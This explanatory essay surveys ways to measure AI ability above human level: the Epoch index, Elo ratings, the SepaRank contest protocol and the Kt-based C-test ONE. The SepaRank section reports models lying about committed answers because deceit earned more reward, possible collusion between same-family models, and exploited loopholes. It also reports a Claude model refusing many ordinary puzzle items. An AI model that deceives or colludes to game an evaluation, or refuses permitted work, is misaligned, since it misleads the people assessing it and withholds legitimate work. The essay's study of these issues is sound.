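New and harder benchmarks can extend the scale, but only if some models link them to the old ones. Suppose someone adds a third test, and C solves none of its 200 items. The test's difficulty could be 8, 12 or 20, because C would probably score zero or close to it in each case. A new model, D, then solves half of test 3 and nearly all of test 2. D's ability equals the difficulty of test 3, which nobody knows, so D could be 5 or 17 units ahead of C. A fourth test, with a difficulty between those of tests 2 and 3, would let us measure the distance between C and D if both got middling scores on it. Epoch AI thinks it has probably overestimated the difficulty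 of its newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them.

A cap stated in ECI points would be hard to set, because nobody can say today what a model at 200 points would be able to do. The benchmarks that will define that part of the scale may not exist yet. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model near the cap could cross it without having changed.

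### One number or many?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the index's assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and prone to surprising errors even where it is strong. In their view, a system's general intelligence depends on how many kinds of goals it can reach by using information, and in how many kinds of surroundings. Turning this into one number would require dividing all possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. Another choice of types and weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different result.

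Chilson and Schwitzgebel oppose what they call the "linear model" of intelligence, the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked in a single order. Epoch AI instead calls its index linear because it treats equal steps as equal improvements. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore more basic than the one about curves, since two systems may have no definite ranking at all, like the two Gemini models on FrontierMath.

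The main reply is that models doing well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. On average, the single ability score Epoch AI gives each model explains 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 models, and 81% on those with more than 40. If this ability were all that two such benchmarks had in common, their results would have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, much higher than if every model had its own unrelated strengths.

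But much of this correlation probably comes from comparing old models with new ones. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16, because both increase with age, but hardly correlated among children born in the same month. GPT-5 beats a small model from 2023 at nearly everything, and a dataset full of such pairs will show a strong common factor. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about five ECI points of one another, so their individual strengths mattered more. Claude models did better than the index predicted on the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a geography test with images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second factor, which he named "Claudiness" and which combines being good at coding with being poor at vision and mathematics.

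Epoch AI can also answer that it doesn't set the weights by hand, since the fit determines each benchmark's difficulty and slope. When it left out benchmarks at random, the estimated pace of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of the paper's units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. But a random selection shares the bias of the full set, which Epoch AI thinks probably favours mathematics and reasoning. The weights are also partly accidental, because a benchmark would count double if its creators had published its two halves as separate tests.

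The correlation also holds only for the kind of system that produced it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, which may indicate broader abilities in people without doing so in AI. The reverse problem arises when the index is applied to people. A person could in principle get an ECI by taking four of the benchmarks, but the score would depend heavily on which four. For example, ordinary people outperformed the leading models on SimpleBench when it came out in 2024, so it would place most adults above those models, while FrontierMath would place the same adults near the bottom. The index has no human anchor, so it can continue unbroken past the level of the best human, but it can't be used to locate that point.

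One number works well for comparing general-purpose language models of different generations, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection matters little there in practice. It matters much more when the models are close in capability or unusual. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a model built for hacking could stay far below a general cap.

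ADeLe deals with this by reporting a profile of 18 abilities. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, the last of which draws on 34 additional benchmarks. A model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method forces these indices to rise at the same long-run pace as the general one, so the cybersecurity index would not show it if models' hacking skills were improving twice as fast as everything else.

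## Ratings from contests between models

Chess programs, or engines, have been stronger than every human for about twenty years. Their developers can still measure each improvement by having engines play each other and calculating ratings from the results, so nobody needs to write harder chess problems.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the standard rating system. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970, according to *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023). The system predicts a player's average score per game, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

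expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. The formula is the logistic curve again, with the opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Lead in points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 750 | 0.987 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

An engine rated 3600 is 750 points ahead of a player rated 2850, roughly the level of the best humans. Since 10^(750/400) is about 75, the odds are 75 to 1 and the engine's expected score is 0.987 per game. In a match of 100 games, the human would score about 1.3 points on average, the equivalent of two or three draws.

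The formula also predicts results between players who have never met. If A scores 75% against B and B scores 75% against C, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing. Multiplying them gives 9 to 1, so A should score 90% against C. This fails if the players beat each other in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. All three would get the same rating, and the formula would predict a 50% score in games that one side always wins.

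### Ratings above the best human

The prediction of 0.987 assumes that engines and people are rated on the same scale, but their ratings are only weakly linked. Top players earn their ratings against people, engines earn theirs against engines, and the two groups play few serious games against each other. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions for games between engines unchanged, but it would lower the human's expected total over 1,000 games from 13 points to 4. Subtracting 200 points would raise that total to 40.

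Even among engines, a rating depends on the list it comes from. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives the engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) gives it 4103 for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. The two ratings differ by 491 points, which in Elo's formula would mean an expected score of 94% for the higher-rated player, even though both belong to the same engine.

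Draws make the best engines look closer in strength than they are. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17, equivalent to an expected score of about 57%. Yet version 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost, and odds of four to one would normally mean a lead of 241 points. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports that version 18 had 8,829 wins, 16,773 draws and 1,398 losses in 27,000 games against nine other engines. Its overall score of 63.8% corresponds to a lead of 98 points, but the lead would be 320 if only wins and losses counted.

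This effect gets stronger as engines approach perfect play. Suppose two engines always draw unless one of them makes a losing mistake. Engine X makes one in every 1,000 games and engine Y one in every 100. X makes a tenth as many losing mistakes as Y but would score only 50.45% against it, a rating lead of three points.

### What rating would a perfect player have?

A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn position into a loss. Nobody knows how to play chess that way, so all estimates of a perfect player's rating are indirect. One estimate starts from how often strong humans could draw against such a player. If a human rated 2800 could draw one game in 50 and lost the rest, the human's score would be 1%, and the perfect player's rating could be only about 800 points higher, or about 3600.

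Another estimate uses the quality of moves. Researchers analysed games from 2006 to 2009 with the chess engine Rybka 3 and found that the average error per move fell steadily as ratings rose. A straight line through their data reaches zero error at a rating of 3571. However, zero error only means that Rybka scored every move as highly as its own choice, and engines have improved a great deal since.

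A more recent argument assumes that the chess engine Stockfish 17 would score at least 25% against any opponent. No player could then be more than about 200 points above it, which puts the limit in the 3800s. The assumption is untested because there is no perfect player to test it against.

There may be no single rating for perfect play, because perfect players can differ in how often they beat weaker opponents. In a drawn position, one might choose the safest move while another might set traps and so earn a higher rating.

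### Who decides which model has won?

The rules of chess determine the result of every game. A beginner can recognise checkmate even when no grandmaster understands the moves that led to it. Contests between language models often have no such rules, so researchers need another way to decide the winner.

Researchers can also rate models by having them play a game with rules. Murphy (2026) had 49 models play 999 games of Agent Island, a multiplayer game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion with a single winner. GPT-5.5 was far ahead with a skill rating of 5.64, compared with 3.10 for the runner-up. A better model can always overtake the leader, so the ratings have no fixed ceiling, but they only measure skill at this kind of game.

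Other researchers let models set each other tasks that software can check. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) did this in the SKATE framework, and *The Token Games* (2026) describes duels with puzzles. For *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems. After a check removed 11 flawed problems, each model tried all the remaining ones it had not written, for a total of 10,062 attempts.

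When software can't check the answers, other models can judge them. In *LivingArena* (2026), judges from a panel of non-competing models must all agree that a question is valid, and a majority then decides whether the answer is right.

Head-to-head comparisons can also separate models that get nearly the same scores. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well models propose hypotheses. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of scores were 4 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. In direct comparisons, the best and worst models in each field were 345 to 490 Elo points apart, so the best would beat the worst about nine times out of ten. The paper calculates that scoring compressed the differences by a factor of 430 to 725, but this number is meaningless because it depends on the 400 in Elo's formula, which is only a convention. Replacing it with 4 would make the factor a hundred times smaller.

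### The Princeton proposal

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, a 2026 Princeton paper by Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, argues that tests with an absolute scale must fail above human ability, because examiners who are weaker than the systems they test can't be sure which tasks are both hard and checkable. Esposito and Zhang make the related point that experts may disagree about the right answers to today's hardest items. But "must" is too strong, because an examiner can set some hard tasks without being able to solve them. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check the result by multiplying. The argument works better for open-ended questions.

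Han and colleagues also think duels are too easy to exploit. A model could ask "What number am I thinking of?", or multiply two large primes and ask its opponent to factor the product. It would then win by having a secret rather than by being more capable. They doubt that judges solve the problem, since a judge may favour models from its own family and would have to be at least as capable as the contestants.

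Evidence from Marro and colleagues suggests that a judge can be much less capable than the models it judges. When they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as final judges of much stronger models, the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1. In their protocol, the judge only has to recognise a specific error, not solve the problem.

The Princeton protocol, SepaRank, replaces the duel with a question to a whole group:

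1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which stays hidden.
2. Five other models, the solvers, each state a probability that the answer is yes.
3. The proposer's reward is four times the variance of these five probabilities, so it earns most by splitting the group.
4. Each solver's penalty is its Brier score, or squared error. A solver with no idea does best by reporting 50%, for a penalty of 0.25. Claiming certainty would cost it 0.5 on average.

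| Situation (the answer is yes) | Solvers' probabilities | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Nobody can know, and everyone admits it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Nobody can know, but one solver is overconfident | 0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Two know, and three admit they don't | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Two are right, and three are confidently wrong | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.96 |

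The second row guards against questions whose answers are secret. Asking "What number am I thinking of?" wins a duel but earns nothing here, as long as the solvers know that they can only guess.

If a judge is available, it can settle the right answer. For example, if the question is what a program returns, running the program is enough. Without a judge, the answer the proposer committed to counts as correct even if it is false, so solvers have to predict that answer. This lets models ask about anything, including matters that nobody can verify.

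The team rates each model by measuring how many standard deviations its rewards as a proposer and its penalties as a solver are from the average for all models. It averages the two results for each round, then adds up these averages over all rounds. Models that do well are chosen as solvers more often, so that proposers gain less from questions that only the weakest models get wrong.

### What eleven models asked one another

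Han and colleagues tested the version without a judge on 11 models from five companies. In one set of games, the proposers wrote short Python programs that returned 0 or 1. In the other, they asked questions in ordinary language. Each set had ten games of 20 rounds, and every model proposed once per round, for a total of 2,200 questions per set. To save money, the team ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings.

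*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human*, an online summary of the paper, gives these scores for the games with programs, where the average of the field is zero:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.9 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 3.3 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −6.9 ± 2.2 |

The ranking in the games with ordinary questions was very similar, though GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were statistically tied. SepaRank scores also correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on 13 existing benchmarks. That suggests the contests measure much the same thing as ordinary tests, although a high correlation is easy to get with only 11 models ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5.

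None of this shows that the method works above human level, where there are no benchmarks to compare it with. The sample questions are well within human ability. One asks whether Windsor in Canada is farther south than Detroit, and another whether France shares a land border with Brazil. Anyone can check in an atlas that the answer to both is yes.

The scores also reflect how willing a model is to mislead others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the third-best solver in the games with programs but came fifth overall. It wrote comments in 92% of its programs and often explained the computation step by step, so the solvers tended to agree on the answer and Opus scored almost no points as a proposer. A simple remedy is to report solving and proposing separately, as *The Token Games* does.

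In the games with programs, models committed to true answers 87% of the time, but lying earned them 2.4 times as much. GPT-5.5 gave a false answer 41% of the time. One of its programs used a quirk of Python, in which a special value called "not a number" doesn't equal itself, but a list containing it does. GPT-5.5 committed to the true result in one game and to the false one in another.

GPT-5.5 did so well partly because the solvers didn't adjust to this strategy. If they had been well calibrated and treated its lies as random, those who understood a program would have put 59% on its real output and the others 50%. The reward for splitting them would then have been less than 0.01, making the strategy almost useless.

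### Secrets, trivia and collusion

The defence against secrets also relies on the solver being well calibrated. GPT-4o mini favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time while remaining confident, and its average penalty of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 for always reporting 50%. With a solver like that, even an unanswerable question can earn the asker a reward, as in the third row of the table of rewards. Han and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be better calibrated, which would strengthen the defence. Some models already hedged sensibly. After an opponent had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no", Qwen 3.7 Max reported 50% on that opponent's next question.

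Trivia is harder to exclude. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, requires that difficulty be "intrinsic, not a missing fact". SepaRank has no such rule. A fact that nobody else knows earns the proposer nothing, but an obscure fact that two of the five solvers know earns 0.24. Solvers' confident mistakes earn the proposer four times as much, so the best strategy is to look for traps, such as the Python quirk. Finding a trap requires some understanding of other models, but the question need not be hard.

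Proposers could also combine many easy questions into one. A solver that is 99% sure of each of 50 independent statements should be 61% sure that all of them are true, while a solver that is 95% sure of each should be only 8% sure. Combining the statements therefore widens the gap between the solvers from four percentage points to 53. Han and colleagues reply that this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, and they didn't see any model do it.

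Collusion is a more serious threat because colluding models can share a secret. If two solvers come from the same developer as the proposer and know something the others don't, the proposer again earns 0.24. SepaRank makes this harder by giving the players pseudonyms and choosing the solvers partly at random. But models from one family might still recognise each other's style, and a developer that wanted a high rating could train its models to do so.

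The pseudonyms also created a loophole. One model's question was whether the solver's own player name was on a list of five. Solvers who answer about themselves will give different answers depending on their names, so the proposer earns a high reward without testing ability. In a later experiment that revealed which player had written each question, GPT-5.5 inferred that Judy's committed answers depended on whether the statement was true of Judy. Han and colleagues allow such questions because they want to reward models for understanding one another.

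Models can also copy successful questions and get the same credit as the models that invented them. According to *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human*, only 3% of the questions in the opening five rounds of the ordinary-language games were duplicates, compared with 20% in the final five.

### What a relative rating leaves out

Like other logistic scales, Elo ratings have no natural zero. *The Token Games* gives 1,000 points to the model whose name comes first in the alphabet and rates the others relative to it.

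SepaRank's scores depend even more on which models take part. Suppose three solvers have average penalties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The best is 1.2 standard deviations ahead of the second. If a weak solver with a penalty of 0.40 joins, the standard deviation grows, and the same 0.05 lead shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations. Under Elo's formula, adding a weak player needn't affect the gap between two others.

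Ratings can also drift over time. If every model in a pool improved by the same amount, they would beat each other as often as before and their ratings would stay the same. In chess, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) checked for drift by judging the quality of players' moves and found little or no inflation. That check relied on engines that play better than the people being judged, and no stronger system exists to judge the strongest AI models.

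Organisers can limit drift by keeping some old models in the pool unchanged. But new models will eventually beat the old ones every time, and the scale will then depend on the chain of models between them. If each of five generations beat the previous one at odds of ten to one, the newest would be 2,000 points ahead of the oldest, with predicted odds of 100,000 to one. Nobody could confirm those odds with a realistic number of games, and a few faulty questions would hide the true odds.

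Relative ratings also don't show what a model can do in the world. This hardly matters in chess, because winning games is the skill people want to measure. But a government can't tell from a model's 300-point lead in a quiz between models whether it can break into a power grid's control system. Regulators could still use a frozen model as the reference for a cap, for example by banning any model that beats it at odds of more than ten to one, but they would need other tests to find out how dangerous a model at that level is.

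## Bits of search: difficulty defined without human test-takers

Contests between models still work above human level, but the ratings only compare a model with its opponents. Another approach is to calculate an item's difficulty from its solution. For example, an examiner might use a rule to write a series such as 2, 5, 10, 17, 26. The examiner can easily check answers because they know the rule, but test-takers have to find it from the series alone. The more candidate rules someone would have to try before reaching the right one, the harder the item. The examiner can estimate that number without giving the item to anyone.

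### Program length and running time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a series is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop produces them. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list. No method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every series. Someone who finds a 60-bit program that prints a series knows that its complexity is at most 60 bits, but some shorter programs may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish.

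In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure, now called Kt, that adds running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program runs)

A 40-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 40 + 10 = 50 bits. The Kt of a series is the lowest such total among all programs that produce it. If a 45-bit program produced the same series in 16 steps, its total would be 45 + 4 = 49 bits, and it would determine the Kt even though it is longer.

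The bits measure the work done by Levin's universal search, which runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the steps for each extra bit of length. A 40-bit program gets about one step in every 2^40. By the time it has run 1,024 steps, the search has taken about 2^40 × 2^10 = 2^50 steps in total, or 50 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of steps.

| Kt | Search time at a billion steps a second |
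|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 13 days |
| 51 bits | 26 days |
| 60 bits | 37 years |
| 100 bits | 40 trillion years |

### The first C-test and universal intelligence

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, a set of letter series. A short program can produce aaaaaaa. The series aacaeag, an example from *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), needs a longer program because it alternates the letter a with every second letter of the alphabet.

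Each series also had to have only one defensible continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because the rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, the rule "one a, then every letter twice" continues it with d, and the two rules are about equally short.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) describes preliminary results from people who took the original test. They did worse on series with a higher Kt, and their scores correlated with their IQ test results. They got very few answers right at difficulty 8 and above.

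Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) applied related ideas to environments in which an agent acts and earns rewards. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each multiplied by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore counts about a billion times as much as one with 40. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but nobody can compute the scores or build AIXI. Hernández-Orallo objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the total. An environment's complexity is also a poor guide to its difficulty, since Go has short rules but is hard to play well.

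Both measures depend on the language in which the programs are written, or the "reference machine". In a language with a built-in list of weekdays, a program for "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" takes a few bits. Without that list, the program has to spell out the names. Program lengths in two general-purpose languages provably differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But that number can be in the thousands, so the guarantee doesn't help when two items differ by ten bits. *Universal Intelligence* points out that requiring one clear answer makes the C-test less sensitive to the choice of machine. This doesn't remove the problem, and the 1998 test used a minimal language with no built-in knowledge of the world.

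### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo published in October 2026, replaces the minimal language with a language model. A "program" is now a description in English, which the model runs by continuing the series as described. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters.

The model's own predictions determine a description's size in bits. A language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. The description's size is the sum for all its tokens, given the terms already shown, so common phrases and words that the series suggests add few bits. Kt is the size of the smallest description that works, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses while following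 it.

One series in the paper begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces these five and continues with Albania and Greece. Other rules also fit, such as the same description with "except Albania" added, or a list of the five countries followed by Japan. To exclude such rivals, C-test ONE considers only descriptions at most about 21 bits longer than the best one, which is the length of the shortest exception clause as measured with Qwen3-14B. A list gets longer with every term it has to contain, so showing more terms eventually pushes it past this limit.

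Five countries are probably too few here, because they are also the first five around the Adriatic, and that rule is just as short as the Mediterranean one. Both rules give Albania next, but the Adriatic list then ends, while the Mediterranean list continues to Greece. An examiner would have to show the series as far as Greece before asking for more.

### How a weak model certifies hard items

The procedure has five steps:

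1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheap Google model, invents a rule on a given theme and lists the terms it produces.
2. The same model follows the rule several more times without seeing the first list. The item is valid only if the results agree.
3. Gemini writes other descriptions of the rule, and rivals that fit the first terms and then diverge. Qwen3-14B prices them all. The software shows more of the series until no rival is cheap enough to count.
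4. Qwen3-14B sees this part of the series together with a description and tries to produce up to 20 more terms. If any description works, the item is certified, and the cheapest one that worked determines its Kt.
5. The models taking the test see only the series. They have to give the next five terms, and all five must be right.

Of 151 items, 107 were valid. Under Qwen3-14B, 71 of these had a single defensible continuation, and it certified 51.

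One certified item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Each term is the name of a month written backwards, cut to three letters and numbered, so the next is enu6. Qwen3-14B couldn't continue the series without help, and with the hint "nth month" it got 4 of 20 terms right. With "Month names reversed", it got all 20. This hint contributes 39.5 bits and the 1,792 tokens Qwen3-14B used contribute 10.8, so the item's Kt is 50.3 bits.

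So a model that fails an item can still certify it for stronger models, because following a hint is easier than finding the rule. This partly answers Han and colleagues' objection to examiners that are weaker than the systems they test. Qwen3-14B can check the answer to the months item, but that doesn't show whether it can tell how hard the item is for a stronger model.

The examiner still has to be able to carry out the rule. Qwen3-8B, a smaller version of the same model, certified only 32 items because it often failed on complicated rules even when it had the full description. Hernández-Orallo estimates that a set of 100 valid items would cost about $140 in calls to Gemini and take less than a week on one graphics card.

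### What twelve models scored

Twelve models took the test, from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored highest. Each had three attempts at every item.

| Kt | Items | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

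The rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval of −0.87 to −0.67. This is a strong result for difficulties derived without test-takers. However, it depends only on the order of the items, so it would be the same if every Kt were squared.

Simpler measures do nearly as well. Counting the characters in a description of the rule gives a correlation of −0.67 to −0.70, and leaving running time out of Kt gives −0.78. Running time could add no more than about 14 bits, because Qwen3-14B could use at most 12,000 tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rules with longer descriptions are harder to find, but it hardly tests the running-time term that Levin added to Kolmogorov complexity. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more on tasks that require much longer reasoning.

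A model's ability is again the difficulty at which its fitted curve crosses 50%. This is 143 bits for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 160 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the ten models also scored on the Epoch index, the two rankings correlate at +0.76. As with SepaRank, a high correlation is easy to get when the models are so few and differ so much in strength.

### The 190 bits above the strongest model

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve falls to a success rate of one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. The paper calls the 190-bit range between these two points the "supra-intelligence window". It is meant to leave room for measuring better models.

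Only ten items are in this range, at 192, 201, 202, 213, 237, 242, 255, 303, 303 and 380 bits. Two future models with abilities of 310 and 370 bits would be hard to tell apart, because no item falls between 303 and 380. The lower end of the range is uncertain too. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 27% of its attempts at the ten items and solved two of them on most attempts. With so few items, its true rate of solving them could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

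The range also depends heavily on the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B and with Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

| Reference machine | Certified items | Hardest item | GPT-5.6 Sol's ability | Its success falls to one in three | Range above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 bits | About 160 bits | 190 bits | 190 bits |
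| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | 187 bits | About 150 bits | 178 bits | 9 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 bits | About 240 bits | 283 bits | None |

Qwen3-14B alone certified the ten items at the top, so the claim of a wide range rests on one small model.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, possibly because strings like "hcr3" resemble attempts to get around its safety filters. The published results use a version that passes refused questions to another model, which wrote about two fifths of the answers. Anthropic's models refused hard items more often than easy ones, so the filters may account for some of the apparent difficulty of the hardest items.

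The word "supra-intelligence" refers only to the models tested. The paper reports no human results for C-test ONE, so the scale doesn't show where the best human would stand.

### An item may be easier than its Kt

The reported Kt is only an upper bound, because the examiner uses the working description it found with the fewest bits, and one with even fewer may exist. For the months item, the hints "Months reversed" and "Months spelled backwards" would have taken 38.0 and 37.2 bits, but Qwen3-14B never tried them. Either would probably have lowered the item's Kt by about two bits.

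The error can be much larger. One item, rated at 237 bits, combines the building materials of the three little pigs with the days of the week. Qwen3-14B needed a description that spelled out both lists, while stronger models could recall them. The six strongest models got 78% of their attempts right on this item, and 61% on a 242-bit item that uses chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. For these two items, the bits mostly measure gaps in Qwen3-14B's knowledge. That doesn't seem true of the other eight items in the top range, on which the twelve models together got at most 19% right.

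A test of superhuman systems needs a lower bound on each item's difficulty, but certification gives an upper bound. Evidence that the hard items are hard comes from models failing them, and a better model could overturn that evidence.

Kt can also underestimate difficulty. A secure hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. The rule "the first byte of the hash of n" is short and runs quickly, so its Kt is low, but no known method would let a solver recognise it from the series. Universal search would eventually reach the rule by trying programs in turn, but a model that has to answer within a few thousand tokens would not. Such items stay out of C-test ONE only because Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash without running code.

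Some items also fit a second rule that the examiner missed. One used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The five terms shown were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, so nobody could know that 13 would appear as 3. Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51, and removing them strengthens the correlation to −0.84. They were easy to spot because several models gave the same "wrong" answer. If only one model is capable enough to find a simpler rule, the test will mark its answer wrong and nobody may notice the error.

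### What does twice as many bits mean?

Hernández-Orallo presents the bits as a ratio scale of ability that could measure the pace of AI progress. The case for a ratio scale is good when the bits measure difficulty. Zero has a meaning, since the reference machine needs no description, and the bits for independent parts add up. Doubling the bits squares the number of search steps, for example from 2^50 to 2^100.

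Bits don't have the same meaning for a model's ability, because models don't run the universal search that defines them. GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success falls from two in three at 129 bits to one in three at 190. Over those 61 bits, universal search takes about two billion billion times as long, but the model's odds of success fall only by a factor of four. A universal search with a fixed amount of time would go from certain success to almost certain failure within about ten bits. GPT-5.6 Sol also had at most 16,000 tokens per answer, or about 2^14, so it can't have tried anywhere near 2^160 possibilities. Presumably, its training has led it to consider the right rules early.

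"Twice the ability" therefore means only that a model has an even chance of solving items with twice the Kt. Like METR's hours, the unit measures the difficulty of the task.

There is some evidence for a true zero. The models' abilities under the three reference machines are close to proportional. Those under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, with no clear offset. An arbitrary zero could differ between machines, as it does between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that would produce an offset. However, two very weak models are near zero on every scale, which makes the pattern look firmer than it is. Without them, the offsets are still compatible with zero but much less certain. The factor of 1.46 also means that a bit is a different unit on each machine, so an ability of 160 bits is meaningless unless the reference machine is named.

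### Do series stand for capability at large?

Finding the rule behind observations is a large part of science, and the theory behind Kt covers any problem whose solution is easier to check than to find. The test items are much narrower. Of the 107 valid ones, 63 involve adding numbers, 50 remainders after division and 36 summing digits. In one 303-bit item that no model solved, each term names a snooker ball and gives a number. The fourth ball is brown, which is worth 4 points. To get its number, the solver has to multiply 4 by 4 to get 16, square that to get 256, sum the digits to get 13, add 4 to get 17 and reverse the digits to get 71. A system that found this rule would be impressive, but it might still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a large program.

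A series also stays the same whatever the test-taker does. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports this as a criticism of the original C-test, because in most real situations an agent has to choose actions knowing that they affect what happens next. Hernández-Orallo accepts the limitation and suggests small games as a next step, with the difficulty calculated from the solution instead of the rules. For Go, the difficulty would be how complex it is to describe a good way to play.

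Training may be the more serious threat. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. In the 1960s, for instance, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests because its author had worked out how to solve them. C-test ONE can generate fresh items, so models can't memorise the answers. But its code is public, so a developer could generate millions of practice items. A model trained on them might gain 100 bits without getting better at anything else. The correlation with the Epoch index comes from models that, as far as anyone knows, had no such training.

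### Does a test need a human frame of reference?

Chollet also doubts that a universal scale of intelligence makes sense. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. One method can therefore be better than another only on some range of problems, which someone has to choose. Chollet grants that the problems in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible ones, but argues that human intelligence is still specialised.

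Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and throwing, so fitness is general in a sense, but no amount of it would help on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Intelligence tests don't reveal such limits because they contain only tasks that people can do. Chollet concludes that researchers should openly choose the range of human tasks as their frame of reference. His own puzzles, the ARC series, require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

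The opposite position is that a test should leave out human culture. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues call their test "human-agnostic" and base it on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference. Hernández-Orallo criticises the test for relying mostly on strings of zeros and ones, and for not requiring a single defensible continuation. The models tested mostly responded with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

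C-test ONE takes a position between these two. Its reference machine learned from human text, so the months of the year have a short description and an arbitrary list of twelve words has a long one. This human frame of reference is a concession to a large part of Chollet's argument, but no human result sets the unit or the top of the scale. The difficulties of the ARC puzzles, by contrast, are calibrated against people, and Hernández-Orallo notes that several versions have already saturated. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) makes a related distinction between an ability and the instrument that measures it, since different kinds of subject may need different tests for the same ability.

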